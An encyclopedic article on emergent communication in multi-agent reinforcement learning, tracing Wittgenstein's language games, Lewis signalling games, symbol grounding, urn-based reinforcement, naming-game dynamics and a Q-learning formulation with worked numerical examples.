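# Emergent language games in multi-agent reinforcement learning and what they show about how meaning arises

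## Language games, signalling games and the symbol grounding problem

Emergent language games are experiments in which artificial agents (robots or computer programs) start without a common language and have to invent one to complete a task together. In a typical game, two agents face the same few objects. The speaker picks an object and produces a word for it, and the listener has to point at the object the speaker picked. Early on, the words are arbitrary syllables and the listener can only guess. After thousands of games, in which the agents keep changing partners and roles, most of them use the same words for the same things, although no human supplied a vocabulary.

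Luc Steels, a Belgian artificial-intelligence researcher, began running language games with colleagues in the 1990s to study how languages could have started. Since about 2016, machine-learning researchers have run similar experiments with neural networks that learn from rewards. Both groups' work bears on the old philosophical question of how a sound or a mark, which usually resembles nothing in particular, comes to be about something. The name of the experiments comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and their simplest mathematical model comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Most of these researchers now know the question in the form that the psychologist Stevan Harnad gave it.

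### The builder and the slab

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) begins with Augustine's account of learning to speak as a child by watching adults name things and move towards them. Wittgenstein found in it a general picture of language, in which each word stands for an object and that object is its meaning. He then imagined a language for which the picture is true. A builder works with blocks, pillars, slabs and beams, and the language has a word for each. When he calls out "slab", his assistant brings him a slab. Wittgenstein asks the reader to think of these four words as a complete language.

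Even in the builder's routine, Wittgenstein argued, knowing what "slab" means comes down to doing the right thing at the call. Pointing at the stones and naming them settles very little by itself, even if the assistant now pictures a slab when he hears the word. If another teacher had pointed at the same stones and said the same words, but drilled the assistant to smash a slab at every call, the assistant would understand the word quite differently. Wittgenstein compared the case to a brake lever, which is a brake lever only in conjunction with the rest of the mechanism. His term "language-game" covers the builder's routine, the drills by which children learn to name things, and the whole "consisting of language and the action into which it is woven".

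Wittgenstein meant the term "language-game" to be very broad. He soon adds numerals, colour samples and the words "this" and "there" to the builder's language; the last two work only with a pointing gesture. He remarks that "Five slabs" can be a report or an order, depending on the part the utterance plays. His list of further language-games includes telling jokes, guessing riddles, testing a hypothesis and praying. He thought Augustine had described a real system of communication but had mistaken it for all of language.

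Steels (2001), in *Language Games for Autonomous Robots*, borrowed Wittgenstein's term "language game" and narrowed it to mean a sequence of verbal interactions between two agents in a specific environment. In his example, Mary sits at a table and says "salt" to her neighbour Pierre. The context is the table with the people and things around it, and the topic is the salt. If Pierre hands her the water, both of them can see that the exchange failed. Mary can then point to the salt, which gives Pierre, who may be French and new to the word, a chance to learn it. Steels kept Wittgenstein's ideas that a word gets its meaning from its role in an activity, as "queen" does in chess, and that the test of understanding is what the listener does next. He also kept the method of studying language in simple cases, which Wittgenstein recommended as a way to clear up confusion about meaning.

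In *The Talking Heads experiment*, Steels (2015) describes his best-known project, in which software agents looked through cameras at coloured shapes on a whiteboard, as a series of "games of reference". The project leaves out other language games that Wittgenstein listed, such as telling jokes and praying. It also has no teacher. The builder's assistant in Wittgenstein's example learns a practice that other people already have, whereas the agents begin, according to the VUB AI Lab in Brussels, with no human-supplied categories and no lexicon. In *How do words get their meanings?*, the same laboratory calls this a "Wittgensteinian language game approach" because the agents construct and negotiate both words and meanings as they interact.

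Jan Pieter Maes, a psychiatrist in Antwerp, disputed the label "language game" in a commentary published with Steels and Belpaeme's (2005) *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, a study of how agents come to share colour words. Maes argued that the agents never leave the Augustinian picture. Their designers gave them the ability to point, to attend to the same thing and to play the game, so learning a language is reduced to attaching labels to categories. Wittgenstein had objected to that picture because pointing is ambiguous to anyone who does not already know how names are used. Maes's objection is only partly fair. As he concedes, the agents' colour categories shift with their success in communicating, so the labels are not attached to finished concepts. But he is right about the ability to play, because the agents invent their words while following rules that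 their designers wrote.

### Lewis's signalling game

If words get their meanings by convention, and people make conventions by agreeing on them, it is hard to see how a first language could begin. Bertrand Russell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), could not imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" voting to call a cow a cow. Lewis answered in his 1969 book, also called *Convention*, that a convention needs no such vote. *Meaningful play* (Correia 2019), a doctoral thesis on Wittgenstein and signalling games, gives the example of two friends who want to meet at one of two cafés but cannot contact each other. Neither cares which café they meet at. Once they happen to meet at one, each has a reason to go back there, because each expects the other to. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people conform to because they expect others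 to conform, and a different regularity would have served as well.

Lewis's signalling game applies this to meaning. The world is in one of two states, t1 or t2. The speaker sees the state and sends one of two signals, m1 or m2. The listener sees the signal but not the state, and performs one of two acts, a1 or a2. (Lewis wrote of a communicator and an audience, and most later authors write of a sender and a receiver.) Both players get the same payoff, which depends only on the state and the act:

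| | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| **t1** | 1 | 0 |
| **t2** | 0 | 1 |

The signals do not appear in the table. They cost nothing, and neither of them suits t1 better than the other does.

A strategy for the speaker assigns a signal to each state, and there are four ways to do that. A strategy for the listener assigns an act to each signal, which again makes four. Correia scores each of the sixteen combinations by adding up the payoffs for the two states, so that 2 means the pair always succeeds and 0 means it always fails:

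| Speaker \ Listener | always a1 | m1→a1, m2→a2 | m1→a2, m2→a1 | always a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always m1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **t1→m1, t2→m2** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **t1→m2, t2→m1** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **always m2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two combinations of strategies score 2, and Lewis called them signalling systems. In one, m1 goes with t1, and in the other it goes with t2. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A player who does so reduces their payoff from 2 to 1 or 0. The meaning of m1 is conventional because the two systems are equally good. With n states, n signals and n acts there are n! signalling systems, so there are six for three states.

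In the top left cell, the speaker sends m1 in every state and the listener does a1 whatever signal arrives. This is pooling, the use of one signal for several states, and it scores 1. If only the speaker changes strategy, the result stays in the first column, and if only the listener does, it stays in the first row. Every entry in both is 1, and neither player can gain by changing alone. So this cell is also a Nash equilibrium, as are the other three corners of the table. The players are stuck because the speaker has no reason to send distinct signals to a listener who ignores them, and the listener has no reason to attend to a signal that never varies.

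In this small game, players can drift out of a pooling equilibrium. A speaker who leaves it neither gains nor loses, so it may start sending m1 in t1 and m2 in t2, and from then on the listener does better by responding to the signal. Pooling is a worse problem if one state is more common. If t1 occurs nine times in ten, a pair that always plays m1 and a1 succeeds in 90 per cent of its games, and anyone who measured only communicative success (the share of games in which the listener does what the speaker intended) would think the pair had a good language. With three states, pooling can also be partial. Suppose the speaker sends m1 in both t1 and t2, and m2 in t3, while the listener answers m1 with a1 and anything else with a3. The pair succeeds in two states out of three, and neither player can improve on that alone.

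Lewis explained the stability of a signalling system by the players' rationality and common knowledge, meaning that each knows the regularity, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, as Correia recounts, thought this demanded far too much of the first users of signals, since birds and ants signal too. He replaced rational choice with natural selection or, in some models, with what *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* calls "simple forms of learning". The usual equation for selection, the replicator dynamics, lets a strategy spread when its payoff exceeds the population's average. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* notes that this equation is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning. *Maynard Smith revisited* stresses a drawback of the equation, which is that the modeller has to list the possible strategies in advance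 and no new ones can appear.

### Learning from reward, with company

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Its basic terms apply easily to Lewis's game. An observation is what the agent perceives before it acts. The speaker observes the state, and the listener observes the signal. An action is what the agent then does, which for the speaker is sending a signal. The reward is a number that the agent receives afterward, here 1 or 0. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from an observation. It usually assigns probabilities to actions, and a Lewis strategy is a policy with no randomness.

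The value of an action is the average reward an agent can expect from taking it after a given observation. In tasks with many steps, value also includes future rewards, and later rewards usually count for less. Agents have to estimate these values, for instance by averaging the rewards they have received so far.

Suppose the two states are equally likely, and the speaker sends m1 with probability p in t1 and with probability q in t2. When the listener receives m1, the value of doing a1 is p / (p + q). If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, that value is 0.9, and the listener benefits from learning to respond to m1 with a1. But the speaker is learning too, so the value can change even when the listener's behaviour and the rules of the game stay the same. If the speaker's recent failures push both p and q to 0.5, the value falls to 0.5, and if p and q trade places, it falls to 0.1.

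In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time from rewards that depend on what all of them do. The central difficulty is non-stationarity, meaning that each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn. The classic guarantees that trial and error will find the best policy assume that the environment's behaviour stays the same, so they do not apply here, and an agent's past experience becomes out of date.

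In one of the table's sixteen combinations, the speaker sends m1 in t1 and m2 in t2, while the listener answers m1 with a2 and m2 with a1, so they score 0. Each player, taking the other as fixed, sees that reversing its own rule would raise the score to 2. If both reverse at once, they score 0 again. Two quick, sensible learners can repeat this forever unless chance or a difference in learning speed breaks the cycle.

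A central program could end it by ordering one of the two agents to stay put. Because the first speakers of a language had no central program, researchers interested in the origins of language mostly rule this out and insist on decentralised learning, in which each agent learns only from its own interactions and has no access to the others' internal states.

### Harnad's dictionary

Lewis's game treats the states t1 and t2 as given. The speaker simply knows which state it is in, and the modeller represents both states and signals as symbols. So even if the signal m1 has come to stand for t1, it is still unclear how either symbol relates to the world.

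In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad raised this question about a theory of mind prominent at the time, which held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. A symbol system, in his sense, consists of arbitrary tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer. Explicit rules combine the tokens purely by their shape, and people can systematically interpret the resulting strings as describing states of affairs. A book's symbols mean something because readers understand them, but the meanings in readers' heads cannot come from further readers. Harnad asked how a symbol system's interpretation could belong to the system itself, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

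Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows rules for turning Chinese strings into other Chinese strings. His answers might satisfy a native speaker, but he would still understand none of them. Harnad's own illustration is trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each character is defined by more characters, so looking them up never leads, by itself, to what any of them mean. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible for an adult learning Chinese as a second language, because code-breakers have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and he believed a mind made only of symbols would be in that position.

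Defenders of the symbolic theory replied that symbols get their meaning when something connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the same problem as explaining cognition itself. Before an agent can use "horse" as a name, it has to pick out horses from an endless variety of images that shade into one another, and tell them from mules and donkeys. His own proposal starts from learned detectors of such sensory categories, but there are several rival proposals.

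### Two research communities

Steels and his colleagues came to these experiments through robotics and an interest in the origins of language, with a first self-organised vocabulary in 1995 and the camera agents a few years later. From 2016 on, machine-learning researchers trained agents to solve puzzles, negotiate, navigate or pick out an image, and let them exchange messages because messages could raise the reward. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Van Eecke and Beuls, 2020) compares the two lines of work and finds much the same mechanism in both. Simulated agents communicate to get something done, and success strengthens the language they used while failure weakens it. The two communities used different terms, with hearers and alignment in one and receivers and policy updates in the other, but their experimental conditions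 differed more. In the language-game tradition each agent takes turns as speaker and listener and learns only from the games it has played itself, while many of the machine-learning experiments kept their agents under central control. Van Eecke and Beuls, who work in Brussels in the tradition Steels founded, wanted machine-learning researchers to adopt the stricter conditions, because human languages emerged under something like them and because agents trained under shared control have trouble with unfamiliar agents.

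## How a shared vocabulary forms from repeated conversations

The simplest way to learn a code is to do more of whatever worked. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) studied this rule in *Learning to signal*, using urns of balls to model Lewis's game with two states. The speaker has one urn for each state, each starting with one ball marked m1 and one marked m2. The listener has one urn for each signal, each starting with one ball marked a1 and one marked a2. In every round, the speaker draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The listener then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and does the act marked on it. Both players put their balls back, and if the act fits the state, each adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn. After a failure, they add nothing.

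Suppose the first state is t2. The speaker draws m1, the listener draws a2, and they succeed. The speaker's urn for t2 now holds two m1 balls and one m2, and the listener's urn for m1 holds two a2 balls and one a1. In the second round the state is t1 and the speaker draws m1 again. The listener is now twice as likely to do a2 as a1, does a2, and they fail. In the third round the state is t1 again, the speaker draws m2, the listener draws a1, and both add a ball. The chance of success in either state is now 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, slightly better than the 1/2 they started with. If these two pairings each succeed nine more times and nothing else does, every urn will hold eleven balls of one kind and one of the other, and the chance of success will be about 85 per cent. The pair will then be close to the signalling system in which m1 goes with t2, mostly because of a lucky draw in the first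 round.

Argiento and colleagues proved that with two equally likely states, the share of successful rounds tends to 1 with probability 1, and each of the two signalling systems is equally likely to emerge. The signals carry no information whenever the speaker's two urns contain the same mix of balls. At every such point the average change in the mix is zero, so the players might have stayed there, but Argiento and colleagues showed that these points are unstable. Once one urn has a slightly larger share of m1 balls than the other, further rounds widen the gap on average, and random draws keep creating such small differences.

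This theorem is about the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) simulated a thousand pairs for a million rounds each. Most had success rates above 99.9 per cent, but three pairs were still below 80 per cent. Those three also eventually found a signalling system.

### Three states or more

With more than two states, the urn rule can fail permanently. Barrett simulated a thousand pairs for a million rounds at each game size, and 9.6 per cent of pairs failed to reach a signalling system with three states, 21.9 per cent with four, and 59.4 per cent with eight. (He defines failure as a success rate below 0.8, but his breakdown for eight states shows that 59.4 per cent is the share below 0.875, the rate for a pair that merges just two states.) More rounds help little, since with four states the failure rate was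 23.2 per cent after 100,000 rounds and still 19 per cent in a batch of a hundred pairs that played 100 million.

One of Barrett's failed three-state pairs had these balls in the speaker's urns after a million rounds:

| | m1 | m2 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **t1** | 186,293 | 3 | 146,829 |
| **t2** | 1 | 206,214 | 1 |
| **t3** | 2 | 126,805 | 1 |

The listener's urns contain the same numbers of balls as the speaker's, because each success adds one ball on both sides. In t1 the speaker sends m1 about 56 per cent of the time and m3 the rest, and the listener responds to both with a1. In t2 and t3 the speaker sends m2, so the listener can't tell them apart and does a2 about 62 per cent of the time and a3 about 38 per cent. The pair always succeeds in t1, and its success rates in t2 and t3 add up to 1, so its overall success rate is 2/3.

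This is partial pooling. The signal m3 is spare, and the speaker could use it for t3, but the listener's urn for m3 is full of a1 balls. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, analyzed a version with even splits. If the speaker alone switches to a separate signal for each state, the success rate falls from 2/3 to 1/2, because the listener still takes the spare signal in its old sense.

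Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that such failures can be permanent under this rule, for any number of signals and any number of equally likely states. The pair's expected payoff rises on average from round to round, but the players may still settle on a flawed code. Such a code can contain synonyms (several signals that stay in use for one state) and bottlenecks (several states that keep sharing one signal), as long as a state with synonyms shares none of them with another state. Every code of this kind has a positive probability of being the one the pair settles on.

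Hu and colleagues' theorem contradicts a conjecture of Barrett's. He had never seen a pair settle below a success rate of 1/2, and he guessed that none would if there were at least as many signals as states. But with eight states and eight signals, a pair can settle on a code in which one state has seven signals and the other seven states share the last one. By Hu and colleagues' formula for the expected payoff, that code has a success rate of 1/4. Such outcomes must be very rare, since none of Barrett's thousand eight-state pairs ended below 1/2.

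Signalling systems form less often when some states are more likely than others. Barrett's pairs found one in 92 of 100 runs when three states were equally likely, in 12 when the probabilities were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and in none when they were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. In the experiments in *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), small groups of people quickly developed conventions in the basic game, but they were also less likely to do so when there were more than two states or when the states were not equally likely.

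Barrett found that one extra signal cut the failure rate with three states from 12 per cent to 1.5 per cent in one batch of runs, though it left a redundant word. Punishment also helped in the right amount. When players removed a ball after each failure as well as adding one after each success, 99.2 per cent of four-state pairs did well, against 78.1 per cent without punishment. With eight states the same penalty was too harsh, and the best mixture tested added two balls for a success and removed one for a failure. Barrett and Zollman interpret this as a benefit of forgetting, because punishment weakens old, partly successful habits that would otherwise keep reinforcing themselves.

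### From a pair to a population

Two players who settle on a private code have done only part of what a language community does. Speakers of English can talk to strangers, and no speaker ever agreed on the vocabulary with all the others. Steels's naming game adds this problem. A population of agents has to settle on names for objects by decentralised learning, in conversations between two agents at a time. Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls (2019), in *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games*, describe the usual script, which in its simplest form runs as follows:

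1. The program picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the listener.
2. The speaker chooses a topic from the objects in view.
3. If the speaker has no word for the topic, it invents one, such as "fusemo". Otherwise it uses a word it already has.
4. The listener looks the word up in its own vocabulary and points to the object it thinks the speaker means.
5. The speaker gives feedback, by nodding if the listener is right and by pointing to the topic if the listener is wrong or has no idea.
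6. A listener who did not know the word adopts it as a name for the topic.
7. Both agents align, which means that they adjust their vocabularies in the light of what happened.

Nevens and colleagues note that agents who invent and adopt words but never align end up with enormous vocabularies.

The last step can follow many rules. The most drastic is to forget every other word for the topic after a success and do nothing special after a failure. In the following example, three agents, A, B and C, play under that rule with a single object, and a speaker with several words chooses one at random.

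| Game | Speaker → listener | Word | Result | A's words | B's words | C's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | bado (new) | fails | bado | bado | none |
| 2 | C → A | kiru (new) | fails | bado, kiru | bado | kiru |
| 3 | B → C | bado | fails | bado, kiru | bado | kiru, bado |
| 4 | A → C | kiru | succeeds | kiru | bado | kiru |
| 5 | B → A | bado | fails | kiru, bado | bado | kiru |
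| 6 | C → B | kiru | fails | kiru, bado | bado, kiru | kiru |
| 7 | A → B | kiru | succeeds | kiru | kiru | kiru |

After game 3 all three agents know "bado", and B has never heard "kiru". In game 4 A says "kiru", and three games later everyone uses it, though no agent ever preferred either word. If A had said "bado" instead, A and C would both have dropped "kiru", and all three agents would have agreed on "bado" immediately.

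Researchers usually follow such a population with three measures. Communicative success is how often recent games succeed. Coherence is how often two agents would use the same word for the same thing. With the random word choice described above, it equals the number of words two agents share divided by the product of their vocabulary sizes, averaged over all pairs. Inventory size is the number of words that an agent or the whole population stores.

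Success can be higher than coherence because an agent can understand a word that it would not say itself. After game 3, the next game has a 5/6 chance of succeeding, since it fails only if A or C says "kiru" to B, but coherence is only 1/2. In a population with high success and low coherence, everybody knows many synonyms, which take up memory.

### Why the vocabulary swells before it shrinks

The drastic rule in the example comes from Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. They wanted the simplest naming game that still works, partly so that they could study it with statistical physics, which deals with the collective behaviour of very many interacting parts. Their agents store no scores and make no clever guesses. They start with empty vocabularies, and any two can meet. There are so many possible words that no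 two agents ever invent the same one for different objects. This rules out homonyms (one word with several meanings) and makes the objects independent of one another, so studying one is enough.

Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues averaged 3,000 runs with 1,000 agents. An agent is equally likely to be the speaker or the listener in its first game. It must invent a word if it is the speaker, and it adopts one if it is the listener. So the number of words invented is about half the number of agents, or around 500 here. Invention then stops, and the agents spread the words among themselves. Most games fail at this stage because the listener rarely knows the speaker's word. The chance of success after t games among N agents is about 3t/N², which is only 3 per cent for 1,000 agents after 10,000 games. The early successes mostly happen between agents who have already met (Baronchelli, Loreto and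 Steels, 2008, *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*).

The inventory overshoots because failure adds words from the beginning, while success, which removes them, needs time to become common. Every failure adds one word to the listener's vocabulary, and every success wipes out nearly everything that both agents know. Suppose each agent holds n words at the peak and N/2 different words are in circulation. If all words are about equally common, the listener knows the speaker's word with probability 2n/N. A failure adds one word and a success removes about 2n, so gains and losses balance when

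1 − 2n/N = (2n/N) × 2n.

For a large population, the left side is close to 1, so 4n² ≈ N. Each agent's vocabulary at the peak therefore grows with the square root of the population, and the total number of words stored grows as N^1.5. The assumption that all words are equally common is crude, but the exponent matches the simulations.

The time to reach the peak and the time to reach full agreement also grow as N^1.5. A population a hundred times larger therefore needs about a thousand times as many games. Because it also has a hundred times as many agents, each agent plays only about ten times as many games, and its vocabulary at the peak is about ten times as large. A large community can thus agree on a word without any central authority and with relatively few games per agent.

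The success rate stays low long after the peak, then rises suddenly to 1 as the agents reach agreement. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues found that the number of games in this final transition grows with population size as N^1.25, while the whole process grows as N^1.5, so the transition takes up a smaller share of the process in larger populations. They explain the sudden rise by a snowball effect, in which the most common word is the most likely to succeed, and each time it does, two agents delete all its rivals. They compare the resulting S-shaped curve with the way new words spread through human languages, where competing words coexist for a while before one quickly takes over. The resemblance is suggestive, but many different processes produce S-shaped curves.

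The minimal game provably always reaches agreement. From any state of the population, suppose that one agent happens to speak twice to each of the other N − 1 agents and says the same word every time. Listeners who did not know the word adopt it at the first meeting, and at the second they succeed and delete all their other words. After these 2(N − 1) games, the whole population has one word. Such a sequence is very unlikely, but it has some probability p above zero. The chance that agreement has still not arrived after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't show how long agreement takes. The scaling laws therefore rest on simulations and approximate reasoning.

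De Vylder and Tuyls (2006), in *How to reach linguistic consensus*, gave a proof that helps explain why agents agree. Earlier theory assumed that each agent hears infinitely many words in every interval of time, but they modelled agents who respond to a limited sample of what they hear. These agents reach agreement through amplification, which means that an agent uses the most common word in its sample even more often than it has heard it. Suppose, for example, that each agent remembers the last three words it heard and says whichever is in the majority. If 60 per cent of the population says "bado", about 65 per cent of samples will have a "bado" majority, so the share saying it rises to about 65 per cent, then 72, then 80, and so on towards everyone. If agents simply repeated a random word from memory, the share would, on average, stay at 60 per cent.

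### How lateral inhibition removes synonyms

Most naming games use a gentler alignment rule than deleting everything. Each agent keeps a score for every pairing of a word with an object, and as a speaker it uses the word with the highest score. After a success, it raises the score of the word it used and lowers the scores of the competitors, which is lateral inhibition. (These scores are close relatives of the action values in Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method.)

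If an agent's scores for "bado" and "kiru" are both 0.5, and each success moves 0.1 from the loser to the winner, one successful use of "bado" changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.4. The agent then says only "bado" when it speaks. Its score for "kiru" can rise again only if other agents use that word successfully with it, which happens less often the less they use the word. A small lead in the population therefore grows. This is the amplification that De Vylder and Tuyls required. The minimal naming game is the extreme case, in which a single success reduces the scores of all competing words to zero.

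The basic urn rule has no such mechanism, which is why synonyms survive. In Barrett's pooled pair, m1 and m3 both meant t1 and always worked, so both kept gaining balls in rough proportion to the number they already had. Success with m1 never removed balls for m3. This redundancy was harmful because, with three states and three signals, using two signals for one state forces the other two states to share the third. If the speaker had stopped using m3 for t1, m3 would have been available for t3.

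Lenaerts, Jansen and colleagues (2005), in *The evolutionary language game*, tested a version in which both speaker and listener inhibit competing pairings. After a success, both agents add 0.1 to the score of the pairing they used, on a scale from 0 to 1. The speaker then spreads a total penalty of 0.1 over its other words for the same meaning, and the listener does the same over its other meanings for the same word. After a failure, they do the reverse. When there were more words than meanings, two agents always settled on one word for each meaning and left the surplus unused. When there were fewer words than meanings, some words had to keep several meanings, the agents differed over which, and their success stayed below the maximum. Populations of ten followed the same pattern but took longer. Lenaerts and colleagues liked this result because they considered synonyms rare in human languages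 and homonyms common. But the homonyms in their experiment came from the shortage of words they had set up.

Lateral inhibition does not lead a population to a single word under every parameter setting. In *The Evolution of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Steels's laboratory, De Vylder analysed how an agent that keeps scores for words responds on average to a population whose habits stay fixed. For some settings he found three stable outcomes: everyone uses the first of two words, everyone uses the second, or the population keeps using each word half the time. Nobody had noticed such problems in the simulations.

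Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, applies this idea to the urn model. His speaker has an urn for each signal, containing balls for states, and draws from the urns in a fixed order. It sends the first signal whose urn yields a ball matching the current state, or stays silent if none does. Once the urn for m1 is full of t1 balls, the speaker almost always sends m1 in t1, so later signals rarely collect t1 balls. The listener's urns work the same way. Shearer proved that these players reach a signalling system with probability 1 for any number of states and any state probabilities, including the cases where the ordinary urn rule can get stuck. The players need no punishment or extra settings, but they must be able to say nothing, which Lewis's speaker cannot do.

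### Who talks to whom

Everything so far assumes that any agent can meet any other. Lipowska and Lipowski (2018) dropped this assumption in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Their agents resemble the urn players more than the agents of the minimal naming game. They all start with the same list of words and a weight for each, and in the simplest version the speaker and the listener both add 1 to the weight of the word spoken. The chance of saying a word is proportional to its weight raised to a power α. With α = 1 this is the ordinary urn rule. With α = 2 a word with twice the weight is four times as likely to be said, which favors common words more strongly.

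When 100,000 agents could all talk to one another, they quickly settled on a single word with α = 2 but not with α = 1. On a square grid of 10,000 agents who talked only to their neighbours, even α = 2 failed to produce general agreement. Patches formed in which everybody used the same word, and then the borders between them froze, so the map looked almost the same after 10,000 units of time as after 1,000. Random networks fell in between: agents agreed on one word when they had ten contacts on average, but not when they had two or three. In a population divided into patches, neighbours would nearly always agree, even though agents in different patches had different words for the same thing.

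Lipowska and Lipowski note that agreement is much easier to reach in the naming game itself, except in networks that divide into strongly separate communities. Borders between patches in the naming game behave as if they were under tension, like the surface of a droplet, so they straighten and small patches disappear. In the urn-like model, by contrast, weights only grow, so after enough conversations the weight of an agent's word is so large that a few neighbours with a different word make hardly any difference.

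Lipowska and Lipowski got the borders moving again by occasionally replacing a speaker with a newcomer whose weights were all 1, so that it could quickly learn the language around it. Replacing speakers also helped when agents had to name several objects. With 10,000 agents who could all meet, ten objects and 50 available words, nearly every object ended up with its own word. With only 30 words, the agents kept using some words for more than one object and succeeded less often. Replacing a speaker about once in 10,000 turns was enough to give each object its own word.

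## The naming game written as a multi-agent reinforcement learning problem

The word scores in a naming game with lateral inhibition work much like the action values in Q-learning. *Language games meet multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Van Eecke, Beuls and colleagues, 2022) explains this connection and rewrites the naming game as a reinforcement-learning problem. It matches up the two research communities' terms so that each can use the other's results. The article takes up a challenge from Van Eecke and Beuls's 2020 position paper, which also listed six properties that such experiments should have.

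An agent that uses Q-learning has a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry is the agent's estimate of the value of a in s, which it updates after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(G − Q(s, a))

Here G is the reward that followed, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the agent moves its estimate halfway towards the reward it just received. In tasks with many steps, G also includes an estimate of later rewards. A naming game ends after one word and one guess, so G is just that game's reward, r.

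### Matching the terms

For the simplest naming game, the two vocabularies correspond roughly as follows:

| Language games | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | In the naming game |
|---|---|---|
| game | episode | one word, one guess, one result |
| topic | the speaker's observation | the concept c that the speaker has to name |
| saying a word | the speaker's action | choosing a word w for c |
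| hearing a word | the listener's observation | the word w |
| interpreting a word | the listener's action | choosing a concept c′ for w |
| word score | action value | Q(c, w) |
| success or failure | reward | r = 1 or r = −1 |
| alignment | learning update | changing the values after a game |
| lateral inhibition | extra updates for actions not taken | lowering the values of competitors |
| invention and adoption | a growing action space | adding a word to the table |

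In reinforcement learning the environment normally supplies the observation, but in many naming games the speaker chooses the topic. *Complexity Reduction in the Negotiation of New Lexical Conventions* (2018) uses one of these games. Choosing a topic is then another action, and the speaker could learn which topics are worth raising.

The game's feedback fits reinforcement learning less well. In the usual script, when the listener guesses wrong, the speaker points to the topic, so the listener finds out the right answer. A reward is only a number, so if there are 100 concepts, a listener who receives −1 learns that its guess was wrong but not which of the other 99 was right. Adopting a word after the speaker has pointed is closer to supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies correct answers, than to learning from reward. A researcher who rewrites the game therefore has to decide whether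 to keep the pointing, which greatly affects how fast the agents can learn.

### One table for speaking and listening

Leung, Turrini and Nowé (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Partner Selection Accelerates Convention Emergence in Language Games*, restate the 2022 learning rule, which goes by the name of bidirectional Q-learning. (Their own study is mainly about how agents choose whom to talk to.) Each agent has a single table, with a row for every concept and a column for every word. A speaker with concept c looks along the row for c and says the word w with the highest Q(c, w). A listener who hears w looks down the column for w and picks the concept c′ with the highest Q(c′, w). Both then receive the reward, which is 1 if c′ = c and −1 otherwise, and each updates the entry it used:

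- speaker: Q(c, w) ← Q(c, w) + α(r − Q(c, w))
- listener: Q(c′, w) ← Q(c′, w) + α(r − Q(c′, w))

After a success, both also lower the competitors. For the speaker, these are the other words w′ for the same concept, and for the listener they are the other concepts c″ for the same word:

- speaker: Q(c, w′) ← Q(c, w′) + α(−r − Q(c, w′))
- listener: Q(c″, w) ← Q(c″, w) + α(−r − Q(c″, w))

Suppose α is 0.5 and a speaker has to name a ball. Its values for the ball are 0.4 for "bado" and 0 for "kiru", so it says "bado". If the game succeeds, "bado" rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7 and "kiru" falls to 0 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0) = −0.5, which strengthens the speaker's existing preference for "bado".

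Suppose the speaker sometimes tries a word at random, as many reinforcement learners do, and says "kiru" instead. If that one game succeeds, "kiru" rises from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, and "bado" falls from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.4) = −0.3. The agent now prefers "kiru". Leung and colleagues' speakers always say the word with the highest value, so they never experiment, but they change words after failures. If "bado" fails, it drops from 0.4 to −0.3 while "kiru" stays at 0, so the speaker will say "kiru" next time.

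The drop from 0.4 to −0.3 is the same in both cases, because −r after a success equals the reward for a failure. Lateral inhibition here means that the agent updates each competitor as if it had tried that word and failed. This assumption may be false, since the listener might have understood "bado", but it is useful. Ordinary Q-learning would leave the untried word's value unchanged, and synonyms could survive as they do under the basic urn rule.

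Leung and colleagues tried learning rates in steps of 0.05 and found that 0.7 worked best for 100 agents with 100 concepts and 100 words. At this rate, three successes in a row raise a word's value from 0 to 0.7, 0.91 and then 0.973, and a single failure then lowers it to about −0.41. At a rate of 1, the value would depend only on the latest result. The best rate is thus closer to the minimal naming game, in which one success deletes every rival word, than to the adjustments of 0.1 that many language-game experiments use.

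According to Leung and colleagues, the 2022 article showed that agents who learn in this distributed way can reach full coordination. But it can take a very long time. When their own agents met at random, it took about 255,000 rounds for 95 per cent of them to share the same lexicon. That is some 25 million games, since every agent starts one game per round. At first about 99 per cent of games fail because the listeners are guessing among 100 concepts. The lack of pointing probably accounts for much of the delay.

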